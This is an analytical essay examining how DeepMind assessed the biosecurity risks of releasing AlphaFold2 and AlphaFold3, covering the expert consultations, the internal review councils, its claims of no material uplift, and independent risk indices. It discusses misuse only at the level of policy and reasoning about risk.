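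One of Smith and Sandbrink's examples challenges the practical-barriers argument. It is an openly shared machine learning model for engineering a protein that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and its developers had emphasised how little laboratory work their method needed. If that was accurate, Smith and Sandbrink argued, open computational methods might reduce or even remove the need for laboratory skill and equipment. This is a much stronger claim than DeepMind's experts are reported to have accepted for AlphaFold2, and it concerns a model that, unlike AlphaFold2, was built to improve proteins.

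Smith and Sandbrink also admitted that access controls might hinder research without preventing misuse. infoDOCKET's *Making Science More Open is Good for Research—but Bad for Security* (2022), an extract from a WIRED article, goes further and calls it naive to think that a paywall holds back people with bad intentions. The social scientist Gabrielle Samuel told WIRED that even really good governance could only mitigate misuse, not rule it out. That is a fair objection to promises of complete safety, but mitigation can still be worthwhile.

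### No known misuse

In September 2022, fourteen months after the release, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that DeepMind was "not aware of any misuse or harm related to AlphaFold" and was still paying close attention. By then, hundreds of thousands of people from more than 190 countries had used the database and code.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely DeepMind was to hear about misuse. Suppose, to pick an arbitrary figure, there was a 2% chance that someone had misused AlphaFold by then. If DeepMind would have learned of such a case nine times out of ten, hearing nothing should reduce the 2% to about 0.2%. If it would have learned of it only one time in twenty, the 2% should fall only to 1.9%. Hearing nothing is stronger evidence against misuse in the first case, whatever the starting figure.

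DeepMind's position was probably closer to the one-in-twenty case. The company could not see what people did with code on their own computers or with a bulk download. Visits to the database would reveal little about intent, because someone developing a vaccine and someone planning harm might look up the same protein. Griffin and colleagues later wrote that DeepMind monitored AlphaFold's adoption and impact, but described this as a way to find beneficial applications and obstacles to wider use.

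The statement is reasonable evidence that AlphaFold2 had not led to any obvious, publicly reported harm in its first year. It is much weaker evidence that no secret weapons programme was using AlphaFold2, because such a programme could take years to produce anything and would try to hide its methods. The interface that DeepMind decided against would have recorded users' requests, giving the company a somewhat better basis for saying that it knew of no misuse.

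## How the AlphaFold3 assessment was carried out

When DeepMind first consulted outsiders about AlphaFold2, few people were discussing AI and biosecurity. By the time it released AlphaFold3 in May 2024, governments had taken up the subject. Griffin and colleagues point to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 and a US executive order that October, both of which mentioned biosecurity. Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes, which were considering how to assess biological risks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, was starting an international forum on AI and biology.

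A widely reported warning had also come from industry. In July 2022, TIME described how researchers at a drug discovery company had found that small changes to their software could make it generate toxic molecules like the nerve agent VX. Unlike AlphaFold, that software proposed new molecules. But the researchers admitted they had been "naive" about misuse, and after that other developers had little excuse for overlooking the risk.

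DeepMind therefore had more published work to draw on in 2024, and more people were likely to examine its reasoning. The document by Griffin and colleagues is the company's summary of its own assessment, published on the day it announced AlphaFold3. Its eight authors include Jumper, as well as Kohli and Dawn Bloxwich, who had co-written the 2022 post about AlphaFold2.

### The seven measures

Griffin and colleagues list seven measures: research, an Ethics and Safety Assessment, expert consultation, a technical comparison with existing resources, security, support for beneficial uses, and policy engagement.

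The research examined how AI tools for biology might develop, how people might use them, and how they could help or harm biosecurity. DeepMind did some of it internally and some with outside partners. In 2022, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues had promised to study AI for biology beyond any single project, and the company appears to have done so. Griffin and colleagues do not name the partners or report any findings. They mention that DeepMind contributed to some recent publications on AI and biosecurity, but do not identify them.

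Their list of possible future work includes modelling potential attackers and moving from assessing single biotechnologies to assessing "suites" of them. Both matter a great deal for a structure predictor, which is most useful to an attacker who already has a laboratory and a biodesign tool. If DeepMind had yet to do most of this work, it probably assessed AlphaFold3 largely in isolation from other tools.

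The Ethics and Safety Assessment was the main written analysis. Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team, which checks proposed models for ethical and safety problems, produced it with the AlphaFold team and outside experts. They identified potential risks and benefits and considered how likely and how large each was. Google DeepMind (2023) had described the general procedure in an October statement to the British government. When a model may pose risks, the team carries out a standardised assessment and updates it at various stages of development. It covers how each risk or benefit might come about and what the developers intend to do about it. According to Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), the company's impact assessments draw on academic literature, outside expertise and its own research.

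DeepMind has not published the AlphaFold3 assessment, so outsiders don't know which risks it covered, whether any of the experts disagreed with it, or how the team expressed likelihood. A word such as "low" could mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another, and that difference matters a great deal when the risk is a catastrophe.

For the technical part of the assessment, DeepMind compared AlphaFold3 with other AI tools for biology and with the Protein Data Bank, which already contains structures of proteins from viruses and other pathogens. Griffin and colleagues do not name the other tools, explain how DeepMind made the comparisons or give any results.

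DeepMind published figures on AlphaFold3's accuracy. Kahn (2024) reports in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes of molecular biology* that in the companies' own tests, AlphaFold3 correctly predicted 76% of interactions between proteins and small molecules, against 52% for the best earlier software. For interactions with DNA, the figures were 65% and 28%. Such gains might save a weapons programme a lot of laboratory work or none at all. To find out, someone would have to work out which harmful projects depend on these predictions and how much better predictions would help them. Griffin and colleagues don't describe such an analysis.

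They don't report any practical test of misuse either. A month before the launch, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart, Bloxwich and colleagues, 2024) described how the company tested Gemini, its general-purpose AI model. Before a release decision, testers used prompts that the development team had not seen, so that the developers could not tune the model to pass. The paper also criticised the field for often testing models without considering how people use them, and recommended experiments with human participants.

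An experiment to measure uplift would be harder to run for AlphaFold3 than for a chatbot. Participants would need scientific training, and a realistic trial might involve months of laboratory work on a harmless substitute for a dangerous project. DeepMind may have had good reasons not to attempt one. As far as the published account shows, it relied on expert judgement and a comparison of tools, and did not measure uplift directly.

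The security measure protects the model from theft. DeepMind trained AlphaFold3 on Google's infrastructure and stores and serves it there, with support from Google's central security teams. Griffin and colleagues note that this applies to all Google DeepMind models, and their wording closely follows the 2023 statement to the British government, so the measure doesn't seem to have come from the AlphaFold3 assessment. It still mattered at launch, when outsiders could use AlphaFold3 only through a website. AlphaFold2 had left little to steal because DeepMind had given it away. Protection against theft doesn't stop legitimate users from misusing the model, a problem DeepMind began to explore separately with a small screening trial on AlphaFold Server.

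DeepMind supported beneficial uses, in line with the advice on fairness from the first consultation. It and EMBL-EBI had launched a free online course on using AlphaFold, which more than 10,000 people had used by May 2024. Almost a quarter of them were in low- and middle-income countries. These figures help show how widely the benefits spread, but they are not evidence about misuse.

Policy engagement consisted mostly of memberships and conversations. DeepMind belonged to the UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, a government advisory group, and was in contact with Britain's AI Safety Institute. It had contributed to NTI's proposed forum and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had launched with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. These contacts may have exposed its staff to informed criticism, but Griffin and colleagues do not report that any of these organisations examined AlphaFold3.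 In May 2024, Google wrote that it had given bodies like the British institute access to "some of our most capable models", but did not say which.

### From the responsibility team to the council

The responsibility team, the AlphaFold team and the outside experts worked on the assessment first. It then went to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which gave further feedback on the release. Griffin and colleagues don't describe the feedback, and it is unclear whether DeepMind changed anything because of it.

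Company sources differ on how much power the council has. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2023 statement that the council recommends whether to continue developing or deploying a model, and on what conditions. *Imagen 3* (2024), a technical report on an image generator published three months after AlphaFold3 launched, describes the council as reviewing models "to make release decisions". The accounts would be compatible if the company nearly always followed the council's recommendations. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names another internal body, the Launch Review forum, as the one that approves model releases. It is unknown who had the final say on AlphaFold3.

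The council is a rotating group of senior leaders from across the company. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page lists its co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. These leaders understand the technology and have the authority to get a plan changed, but they also work for the company that wants to release the model.

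The council got at least some of its information through other employees. Griffin and colleagues say it reviewed the assessment, and they don't mention any direct contact between its members and the outside experts. If a virologist had objected strongly to part of the plan, the council might not have learned of the objection or its seriousness unless the staff who prepared the assessment had conveyed both.

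This council is probably the Institutional Review Committee (IRC), which endorsed the AlphaFold2 release plan, under a new name. In October 2023, Google DeepMind wrote that the council had been meeting regularly for more than five years, so since 2018 or earlier. But Kavukcuoglu and colleagues mentioned only the IRC when they explained the company's internal reviews in 2022, and in June 2023 The Next Web (TNW) was still describing an internal review committee with the IRC's mix of members. It would be odd for both accounts to leave out a separate council that had been reviewing projects all that time. A change of name between June and October 2023, soon after DeepMind became Google DeepMind, would explain both the omissions and the council's stated age.

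The company does not appear to have confirmed the change. The membership may have changed too, since the 2022 description of the IRC emphasised its mix of disciplines, while later descriptions of the council emphasise its members' seniority. If the two are the same body, AlphaFold3 went through roughly the same internal review as AlphaFold2, and the council did not add a layer of scrutiny in 2024.

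### How many experts, and which ones

The launch announcement and the biosecurity document both give the number of outside experts as more than 50. The wording suggests that this is not the size of the AlphaFold3 consultation, so the figure probably doesn't show that DeepMind consulted many more people than it had for AlphaFold2.

In the announcement, Google DeepMind wrote that, building on its consultations for AlphaFold2, it had "now engaged with more than 50 domain experts" about "successive AlphaFold models". Griffin and colleagues count the 50 experts "over the course of the AlphaFold development life cycle" and date the company's biosecurity work on AlphaFold from 2020. Both descriptions seem to give a running total that includes the roughly 30 people consulted about AlphaFold2.

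In that case, about 20 of the experts were new, or between 12 and 28 if "over 30" means 31 to 39 and "more than 50" means 51 to 59. DeepMind has not published either exact total or said how many experts were in both groups.

The number of people who advised on AlphaFold3 may also differ from the number of new experts. DeepMind may have consulted some of the original 30 again, since they already knew the subject and could have compared the two models. More than 50 people advised on AlphaFold3 if DeepMind went back to all of them, but the figure could be as low as a dozen if it went back to none. Some of the new experts may not have worked on AlphaFold3, since DeepMind could have consulted them about AlphaFold2 after its release.

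The announcement says that DeepMind engaged with "specialist third parties" as well as the 50 experts, but DeepMind has not explained the term. These third parties could be companies, think tanks or testing organisations, and they may be the unnamed partners in its research.

Three descriptions of the experts appeared on launch day, and they differ:

- Griffin and colleagues describe fields "ranging from DNA synthesis, to virology, to national security".
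- The launch announcement refers more generally to biosecurity, research and industry.
- Jumper told Kahn that Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs had consulted experts in biosecurity, bioethics and AI safety.

The descriptions can all be true of one large group, especially since "ranging from" introduces examples, not a full list. The fields Griffin and colleagues name are more closely tied to misuse than those in the 2022 account. A DNA synthesis specialist knows how hard it is to make physical DNA from a digital sequence and what checks customers face when ordering it. A virologist can judge whether knowing how a viral protein binds would help someone alter a virus. Even 20 newcomers could have improved the assessment considerably if most had this kind of expertise.

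How much the experts contributed also depends on what DeepMind asked them to do. Griffin and colleagues write that the company wanted to understand the experts' views on potential benefits and risks. As with AlphaFold2, it is unclear whether the experts could use the model before its release or how long they spent on the question. Griffin and colleagues also do not mention whether the experts saw the finished assessment.

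DeepMind did not always consult so widely. In September 2023 it released AlphaMissense, a system based on AlphaFold2 that predicts which small changes to human proteins are likely to cause disease. The company published the code but withheld parts of the model to prevent potentially unsafe uses. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, cites MIT Technology Review in reporting that DeepMind's responsible AI team and one anonymous outside biosafety expert assessed that decision. It is unclear whether that person counts among the 50. The number of experts consulted is not a reliable measure of DeepMind's caution, since this restricted release apparently involved a single outsider and an earlier open release followed a review with more than 30.

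### A broad definition of biosecurity

Griffin and colleagues define biosecurity as protection against "high-impact biological risks", whether they arise naturally, by accident or from weapons. They acknowledge that in the past the word often meant protection against deliberate misuse, and that preventing accidents was traditionally called "biosafety". They justify the wider meaning by pointing out that pandemics have caused most of the harm, including an estimated 27 million excess deaths from COVID-19, and that biological attacks have been extremely rare since an international treaty banning biological weapons came into force in 1975.

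The definition of biosecurity determines whether the assessment covers AlphaFold3's benefits as well as its risks. Under the narrow definition, an assessor asks whether AlphaFold3 would help an attacker and treats its value for vaccine research as a separate matter. Under the broad one, a better vaccine is itself a gain for biosecurity, so the assessor weighs it against the risks. For example, a tool that would cause 100 extra deaths a year from deliberate attacks but prevent 1,000 from natural outbreaks would still improve biosecurity overall under the broad definition.

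DeepMind gave several examples of such benefits. In 2022, Matthew Higgins and colleagues at the University of Oxford used AlphaFold to help determine the full structure of a protein on the surface of the malaria parasite. They could then see where antibodies that block the parasite's transmission attach to the protein, which is useful for designing a vaccine. For AlphaFold3, Griffin and colleagues cite a complex of protein and RNA from the parasite that causes East African sleeping sickness, whose structure researchers had already determined by experiment. The model reproduced that structure with high accuracy, which is good evidence that it works but only indirect evidence that it will lead to new drugs.

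There is a strong case for counting benefits. Infectious diseases kill people every year, so withholding a useful research tool could lead to deaths, just as releasing a dangerous one could. Griffin and colleagues also thought that most publications on AI and biosecurity had concentrated on risks, and wanted to correct the imbalance. But an assessment that relies on known cases will tend to find more benefits than harms, because scientists publish their successes with AlphaFold and someone using it to develop a weapon would keep quiet.

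DeepMind judged AlphaFold3's risks by comparison with other available tools. If those tools could do much of what AlphaFold3 does for an attacker, they could probably do much of it for a vaccine researcher as well. Yet Griffin and colleagues describe the benefits without estimating how many of them scientists could have obtained some other way. A consistent assessment would compare only the extra benefit with the extra risk, separately for each way of releasing the model, since a website with some controls might provide most of the benefit at less risk than a free download.

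DeepMind has kept the same broad approach. In July 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs presented a "bioresilience" programme to prevent misuse of their models and to detect and respond to natural outbreaks.

### The two assessments compared

The 2024 assessment looks much more systematic on paper than the one before AlphaFold2's release, but that may be partly because DeepMind reported more about it. In July 2022, Hassabis told TIME that "the assessment came back" with the finding that the benefits of releasing the AlphaFold Database far outweighed any risks. In its 2023 statement, Google DeepMind cited the consultations around the database as an example of how outside experts support its ethics and safety assessments. DeepMind may therefore have written a similar assessment for AlphaFold2 without describing it in the 2022 post. The clearest advances in 2024 were that DeepMind made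 an explicit comparison with existing tools and published an account on launch day, when critics could still respond before it released the code and weights.

| | AlphaFold2 (2021) | AlphaFold3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | Over 30 | More than 50 in total, probably including the earlier group |
| Fields named | Biology research, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights | DNA synthesis, virology, national security, biosecurity, bioethics, AI safety, industry |
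| Experts' role | Discussions with DeepMind | Consultation and work on the written assessment |
| Written assessment | Mentioned by Hassabis; form unknown | Ethics and Safety Assessment; unpublished |
| Comparison with existing tools | None reported | Protein Data Bank and unnamed AI tools; results unpublished |
| Practical test of misuse | None reported | None reported |
| Internal review | IRC endorsed the release plan | Responsibility and Safety Council gave feedback |
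| Detailed public account | Blog post 14 months after release | Seven-page document on launch day |

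## What DeepMind concluded about AlphaFold3, and whether the reasoning holds

Griffin and colleagues concluded that DeepMind could release AlphaFold3 safely, and that the model did not lead to a "material uplift in risk" compared with "other readily available state-of-the-art structure prediction tools". Jumper instead told Fortune, in Kahn's paraphrase, that the potential benefits to science far outweighed the marginal risk that AlphaFold3 might pose in the creation of bioweapons. DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about AlphaFold2, that the model would not make it "meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins".

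### Three claims about risk

All three claims are reassuring, but they compare AlphaFold with different things and cover different kinds of harm.

| Claim | What the model is compared with | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 does not make harm meaningfully easier (2021 assessment, published in 2022) | Not stated, but apparently a world without AlphaFold2 | Harm with proteins |
| AlphaFold3 brings no material uplift (Griffin and colleagues) | Other structure predictors | Biosecurity risk in general |
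| AlphaFold3's benefits far outweigh its marginal risk (Jumper, reported by Kahn) | AlphaFold3's own benefits | Bioweapons |

Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose biological attacks would cause an average of 100 deaths a year without structure predictors, existing predictors have raised this to 150, and AlphaFold3 raises it to 151. The claim of no material uplift is then true, because one more death on top of 150 is a small change. But predictors as a group have made harm considerably easier, so the 2021 claim would be false if DeepMind had made it about all of them. Jumper's claim also depends on the benefits. He is right if AlphaFold3 saves 1,000 lives a year that other tools would not have saved, but wrong if it saves none, however small the added risk.

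Now suppose that existing predictors add nothing to the original 100 deaths, while AlphaFold3 raises them to 150 and saves 10,000 lives through better medicines. Jumper would then be right, but the claim of no material uplift would be false.

If the 2021 claim holds for AlphaFold3, the 2024 claim probably does too, because a tool that barely helps an attacker who had nothing before is unlikely to greatly help one who already had something similar. But the 2021 claim covers only harm with proteins. AlphaFold3 also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, so it could add to the risk from those even if the risk from proteins stayed the same.

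Jumper's "marginal risk" is ambiguous too. It could mean a small risk, as in everyday English, or the risk a tool adds beyond what existing tools allow, which can be any size. The phrase usually has the second meaning in this field, including in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Kahn's paraphrase fits both meanings.

The easiest of the three claims to satisfy is that benefits outweigh risks, because a tool of enormous scientific value could add a serious risk and still meet that standard. In its own document, DeepMind makes the more demanding claim of no material uplift.

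### What the accuracy figures can show

Griffin and colleagues' conclusion that AlphaFold3 brings no material uplift in risk holds only if prediction accuracy is not what limits an attacker, a premise they do not spell out. The premise matters because AlphaFold3 was a large scientific advance, making about half as many errors as its rivals. According to the launch figures, it was right in 76% of predictions for small molecules, against 52% for its rivals. For DNA, the figures were 65% and 28%.

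The premise matters more when wrong predictions take up more of a project's time. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled team 100 weeks. If wrong predictions take up 4 of those weeks, halving the errors saves about 2 weeks, which hardly changes anything. If they take up 60, it saves about 30.

A second way of doing the calculation is less favorable to DeepMind. Suppose the project depends on a single prediction, a wrong one ends it, and everything else the team has to do succeeds only one time in a thousand. The overall chance of success is 0.052% with the older software (52% of 0.1%) and 0.076% with AlphaFold3. The difference is only 0.024 percentage points, but it is a 46% increase, and with the DNA figures the chance would more than double. Making one step more reliable raises the overall chance of success by the same proportion, however unlikely the other steps are to succeed.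 So the difficulty of laboratory work doesn't by itself make better predictions harmless.

This second version exaggerates, because a real team would notice a failed experiment and try again. Still, it shows that the answer depends on what "material" means, which Griffin and colleagues do not define. The increase sounds immaterial when expressed as 0.024 percentage points, but not when expressed as a 46% rise in the chance of a catastrophe.

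There is still a good case for the premise. Some of the evidence comes from studies of chatbots reviewed in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). In a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though those with access made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. In another study, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. Evidently, digital help does not easily lead to success in the laboratory. However, these studies tested novices using chatbots, and the people best placed to misuse AlphaFold3 are experts.

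In the case of experts, history is a better guide. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review led by the research lab of the AI company Cohere, quotes researchers from the Soviet biological weapons programme on how complicated it was to produce a new bacterial strain, even with the resources of a state.

Knowing a molecule's shape is also different from knowing what it does in a living body. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, a paper in PLOS Computational Biology, notes that efforts to collect data on sequences and structures have succeeded, while a shortage of data on function still holds the field back. If that is right, AlphaFold3 improves knowledge of structure, which was already in better supply than the knowledge of function an attacker would also need.

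Griffin and colleagues also report the argument that ways of causing harm without AI appear much easier than designing something new. If so, a group that only wants to hurt people would have little reason to use protein structures. The argument is less reassuring about a state programme that wants a weapon with particular properties.

The launch figures may also overstate how well AlphaFold3 performs on problems relevant to biosecurity. In *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) tested whether AlphaFold3 and two other tools could serve as safety filters, using well-studied interactions between viruses and their hosts. The tools missed a substantial number of these interactions, despite having been trained on many of the same viruses, and Feldman and Feldman concluded that they were inadequate as filters. The same unreliability would hinder an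 attacker, although an attacker can use a tool that is right some of the time, while a filter has to be right nearly always.

Chan and colleagues describe an analysis arguing that other researchers have overstated how much a lack of tacit knowledge hinders laboratory work. They also point out that well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms, because they start from a high level, but that a modest improvement in their abilities could matter more, which an average across all possible attackers would hide.

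Researchers could test the premise fairly directly by giving several experienced teams the same harmless protein engineering goal, having half use AlphaFold3 and half use the best older software, and counting the rounds of laboratory work each team needed. If both groups needed about the same number of rounds, accuracy was not the limiting factor, at least for that kind of project. A simpler check would be to use the records of finished projects to count how often a wrong structure caused the delay, rather than a failed procedure or a missing ingredient.

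### Whether AlphaFold is a design tool

Griffin and colleagues also argue that AlphaFold needs a different approach to biosecurity because it is not a biodesign tool "that can be used to design a new protein". They write that biosecurity specialists have worried in particular about biodesign models.

Yet in 2021 Hassabis thought that designers of synthetic proteins would probably benefit most from AlphaFold2's open code. He told Kahn that because such proteins do not exist in nature, the designers would not find them in the AlphaFold Database and would have to run the model themselves.

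The two statements are compatible if the later one means that AlphaFold cannot design anything by itself, which is true. But Griffin and colleagues wrote "can be used to design", and people do use AlphaFold to design proteins in the ordinary sense of those words. Architects similarly design better houses with software that calculates whether a roof will stay up, even though the software doesn't draw the house.

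The narrow reading also leaves out the danger the specialists had in mind, which Griffin and colleagues summarize as attackers using biodesign models "in concert with other technologies". A structure predictor is an obvious candidate for one of those technologies. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge a "shared intellectual lineage" between AlphaFold and protein design models, and they accept that AlphaFold has supported progress in design. But those concessions are about where design tools came from, and Griffin and colleagues do not go on to discuss what happens when someone uses AlphaFold and a design model together.

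Two years later, the industry was still making much the same distinction. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concentrates on tools that materially contribute to biological design and engineering. It mostly sets aside analytic tools, including those for benign interpretation or quality control. AlphaFold3 could fit either category. Biologists can use it to interpret blurry microscope data, which is analysis. They can also use it to discard bad designs before making them, which is quality control but also contributes to design.

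DeepMind's distinction has some value. A predictor helps less than a tool that proposes molecules, because someone with only AlphaFold3 still has to come up with the molecules themselves. This is a reason to expect a smaller risk, but not enough to determine how large the risk is.

### The moving baseline

Griffin and colleagues compared AlphaFold3 with tools that were readily available in May 2024. One of these was AlphaFold2, which DeepMind had released for free, so the company had helped set the standard against which it judged AlphaFold3.

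This can go wrong without anyone being careless. Suppose each of ten successive releases makes a harmful project 8% easier than the one before, and every developer regards anything under 10% as immaterial. All ten releases would pass, and together they would make the project more than twice as easy, even though nobody had approved an increase of that size.

The usual reply is that a developer can only decide about its own model, and that withholding it achieves little when attackers can get an equivalent elsewhere. This reasoning is right for a decision about a single release, and the alternative would hold each developer responsible for everything its rivals have published.

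But the reply works only if an equivalent tool exists. By the companies' own figures, nothing available in May 2024 matched AlphaFold3 on small molecules or DNA. DeepMind could not consistently claim both that its model was far ahead of every rival and that an attacker already had something just as good. It could claim that the lead made no difference to an attacker, but that depends on the premise about accuracy. Open models released after AlphaFold3 have strengthened the reply, but they could not have justified a decision made before they existed.

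The reply also tends to become true as developers act on it, because each one who releases a model on the grounds that others are available gives the next developer the same reason.

One remedy is to keep two baselines. The tools available today are the right comparison for deciding whether to release a model. A fixed reference point, such as the tools available in 2020, would show how far total risk had risen. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* recommends that studies report how much risk a model adds relative to existing tools, including the internet. This is useful but provides only the first baseline. No single company is well placed to track the total, because it depends on what everyone else releases, but a government or an independent research group could.

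### What independent assessments found

Several outside groups have assessed AI tools for biology since 2024. None of the groups described here appears to have published a risk rating for AlphaFold3 itself, so their assessments can support or weaken DeepMind's conclusion only indirectly. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites some researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk and others who think AI tools are highly likely to help people make chemical or biological weapons.

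The most authoritative study is probably *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. A committee of experts reviewed the evidence on what AI changes at each stage of biological work and agreed on the study's conclusions. According to *From capability uplift to capability governance*, a later article that builds on the study, the committee found that AI helps most with coming up with ideas and designs, and that experimental validation is still a major bottleneck. A summary figure in the study also describes AI models as limited in how well they can model and predict pathogenesis, the process by which an infection causes disease.

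This supports DeepMind's argument, since it identifies laboratory work as the main obstacle. It also puts tools like AlphaFold in the part of the work where AI helps most.

The Cohere-led review reached a more firmly reassuring conclusion in December 2024. The reviewers examined the published evidence on two possible dangers, chatbots that help people plan attacks and biological tools that help them make something harmful. They found no known case of anyone using a biological tool to cause real-world harm, and judged the danger of such tools "currently limited". They also thought the risk came mainly from states and other sophisticated users, because the tools require much skill, equipment and money.

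Some of the review's evidence is out of date, however. To show how brittle the tools are, it cites studies in which AlphaFold2's structures worked less well than experimental ones in drug-design software. It also cites a complaint that AlphaFold models cannot take account of temperature, acidity, or the binding of ions, small molecules and other proteins. But AlphaFold3, which had already been out for seven months, was built to predict that kind of binding. The review's reasoning about laboratory barriers is sounder, because those barriers don't depend on the version of AlphaFold.

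*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* starts from the capabilities that would be worrying in any model and does not grade particular products. It argues that most biological research poses very little risk to society, but a limited part could expose the public to dangerous pathogens through an accident or deliberate misuse. Evaluators should therefore identify the capabilities that belong to that part and test for them. By this approach, whether AlphaFold3 is a "structure predictor" or a "design tool" matters less than whether it gives someone a capability of concern, alone or with other software. DeepMind's comparison with other predictors would not answer that question, since the tools being compared could be equally worrying.

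The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools comes closest to a product-by-product rating. RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, produced it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the team identified 1,131 tools in eight categories, selected 57 of the most advanced, and gave each a combined score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. The team judged that about half of the 57 needed no immediate action, placed 26% in a middle group, and recommended action for the remaining 23%.

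RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the same results as counts, with 13 tools rated red and 15 amber. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the highest-risk group were fully open source, which would be 8 of the 13. That high share is partly a result of the scoring, because an openly available tool gets a higher score than an equally capable one kept private. Chan and colleagues found no correlation between a tool's dangerous capabilities and how accessible it was. This is more telling, because it suggests that developers as a group have not been more careful with the more dangerous tools.

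It is unknown whether AlphaFold3 was among the 57, because the index does not name the tools it scored. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, take this to be deliberate, since a public list of the most dangerous tools could serve as a guide to misuse. Structure prediction is not one of the eight categories. The closest is protein engineering, which had the most tools needing immediate action, but that result mainly concerns tools built to change proteins.

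The index's red group is relevant to DeepMind's argument because it included tools that predict which mutations might help a dangerous pathogen escape the immune system. Like AlphaFold, those tools make predictions, so a predictive tool can be among the most worrying, depending on what it predicts. A protein's shape is much more general information than a pathogen's ability to escape immunity, and further from any particular harm, so AlphaFold3 would probably score lower on capability. Its availability score would have changed during 2024, when access expanded from a website to weights that academics could apply for.

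RAND's page says the index's successor, the Risk Index Observatory, is still in development. RAND plans to update it continuously as new tools appear, publish summaries on a public website, and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted government users. It also plans a calculator that developers could use to estimate the risk of their own models. Continuous tracking could help with the moving baseline if RAND keeps old and new scores comparable.

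Only Chan and colleagues rate a category that clearly includes structure predictors. Their table of capabilities puts "protein design / structure" in the moderate tier, below automated laboratory experiments and above data analysis. This category combines structure prediction with design, and DeepMind relies on the distinction between them, so the rating offers limited guidance on AlphaFold3. Chan and colleagues also describe their tiers as a rule of thumb, not a validated scoring system.

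In a short correspondence article, Wang and colleagues judged structure prediction methods more harshly. According to *Sequence-Based Protein–Protein Interaction Prediction and Its Applications in Drug Discovery*, they named these methods, along with models trained on whole genomes, as a significant threat to global biosecurity.

Outsiders have largely not tested DeepMind's specific claim that AlphaFold3 adds nothing material beyond what other predictors offer. The independent work makes the claim plausible by confirming that laboratory work is still hard, but it gives much less support to the idea that a structure predictor is harmless because it is not a design tool.

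### Judging one tool or several

DeepMind left the assessment of tools in combination for possible future work. The need for it has since become more obvious because of AI agents, which are language models that can plan a task, run other software and act on the results. Griffin and colleagues wrote that people need scientific expertise to use AI biology models effectively, and Kahn made the same point about AlphaFold3. If an agent can supply some of that expertise, it lowers one of the barriers to using the model effectively, even though the model has not changed.

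Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested this at RAND. They first asked agents based on seven leading language models to choose a suitable biological tool for a given function, such as designing a protein. Many scored around 80%, but all did worse when given a realistic scenario in which they had to work out which function they needed.

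The agents then tried to use two tools on simple tasks: EVEscape, which predicts whether viral proteins can escape the immune system, and ESM3, which designs proteins and predicts their properties. The agents could run both, but most could not do so consistently, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. Giving them more biological information in their instructions did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues concluded that agents may make such tools usable by non-experts, and that the question deserves more specific testing.

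AlphaFold3 was not one of the two tools, and completing a dangerous project takes much more than being able to run a program. But mishandling data is the kind of error that better agents tend to stop making. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude has already designed new binding proteins autonomously, and that laboratory tests confirmed the designs.

Combining tools can also add a safeguard, because a language model can refuse a request. Chan and colleagues point out that biological models cannot do this or assess a user's intent. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the leading models with private weights often declined to help, or a content filter blocked them, particularly when a task involved viral proteins. This protects against misuse by a novice who depends on such an agent, but not by an expert who can run the biological tool directly.

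Assessors have been slow to examine combinations of AI tools, partly because they have lacked ways to measure them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a wide-ranging risk report, left out language models' use of biological tools because no standard tests existed. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) later introduced a benchmark of language models using protein design tools. DeepMind could not have used such work in May 2024, but it could have asked experts to judge combinations that already existed, such as AlphaFold3 with an open protein design model. Griffin and colleagues do not say whether it did.

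In their table, Chan and colleagues rate the risk from protein design as moderate in isolation, but higher when the user can also order synthetic DNA, works inside a trusted institution, or has an AI agent to carry out the steps. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, likewise attributes the risk to the combination of advanced AI models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing.

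Even so, assessing AlphaFold3 in combination with other tools would not necessarily overturn DeepMind's conclusion. If someone could use an older structure predictor in the same set of tools and get nearly the same result, AlphaFold3 adds little, even if the set as a whole is dangerous.

The case for concern about AlphaFold3 is strongest when other tools make accurate prediction more valuable. The more candidates a design tool proposes, the more laboratory work a better predictor can save by showing which few are worth making. If robots later make laboratory testing cheap, a team can test every candidate, and the predictor matters less even though the whole project has become easier. AlphaFold3's contribution to risk therefore depends on the costs of design and laboratory work, both of which have been changing since DeepMind made its assessment.

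## What happened after the AlphaFold3 release

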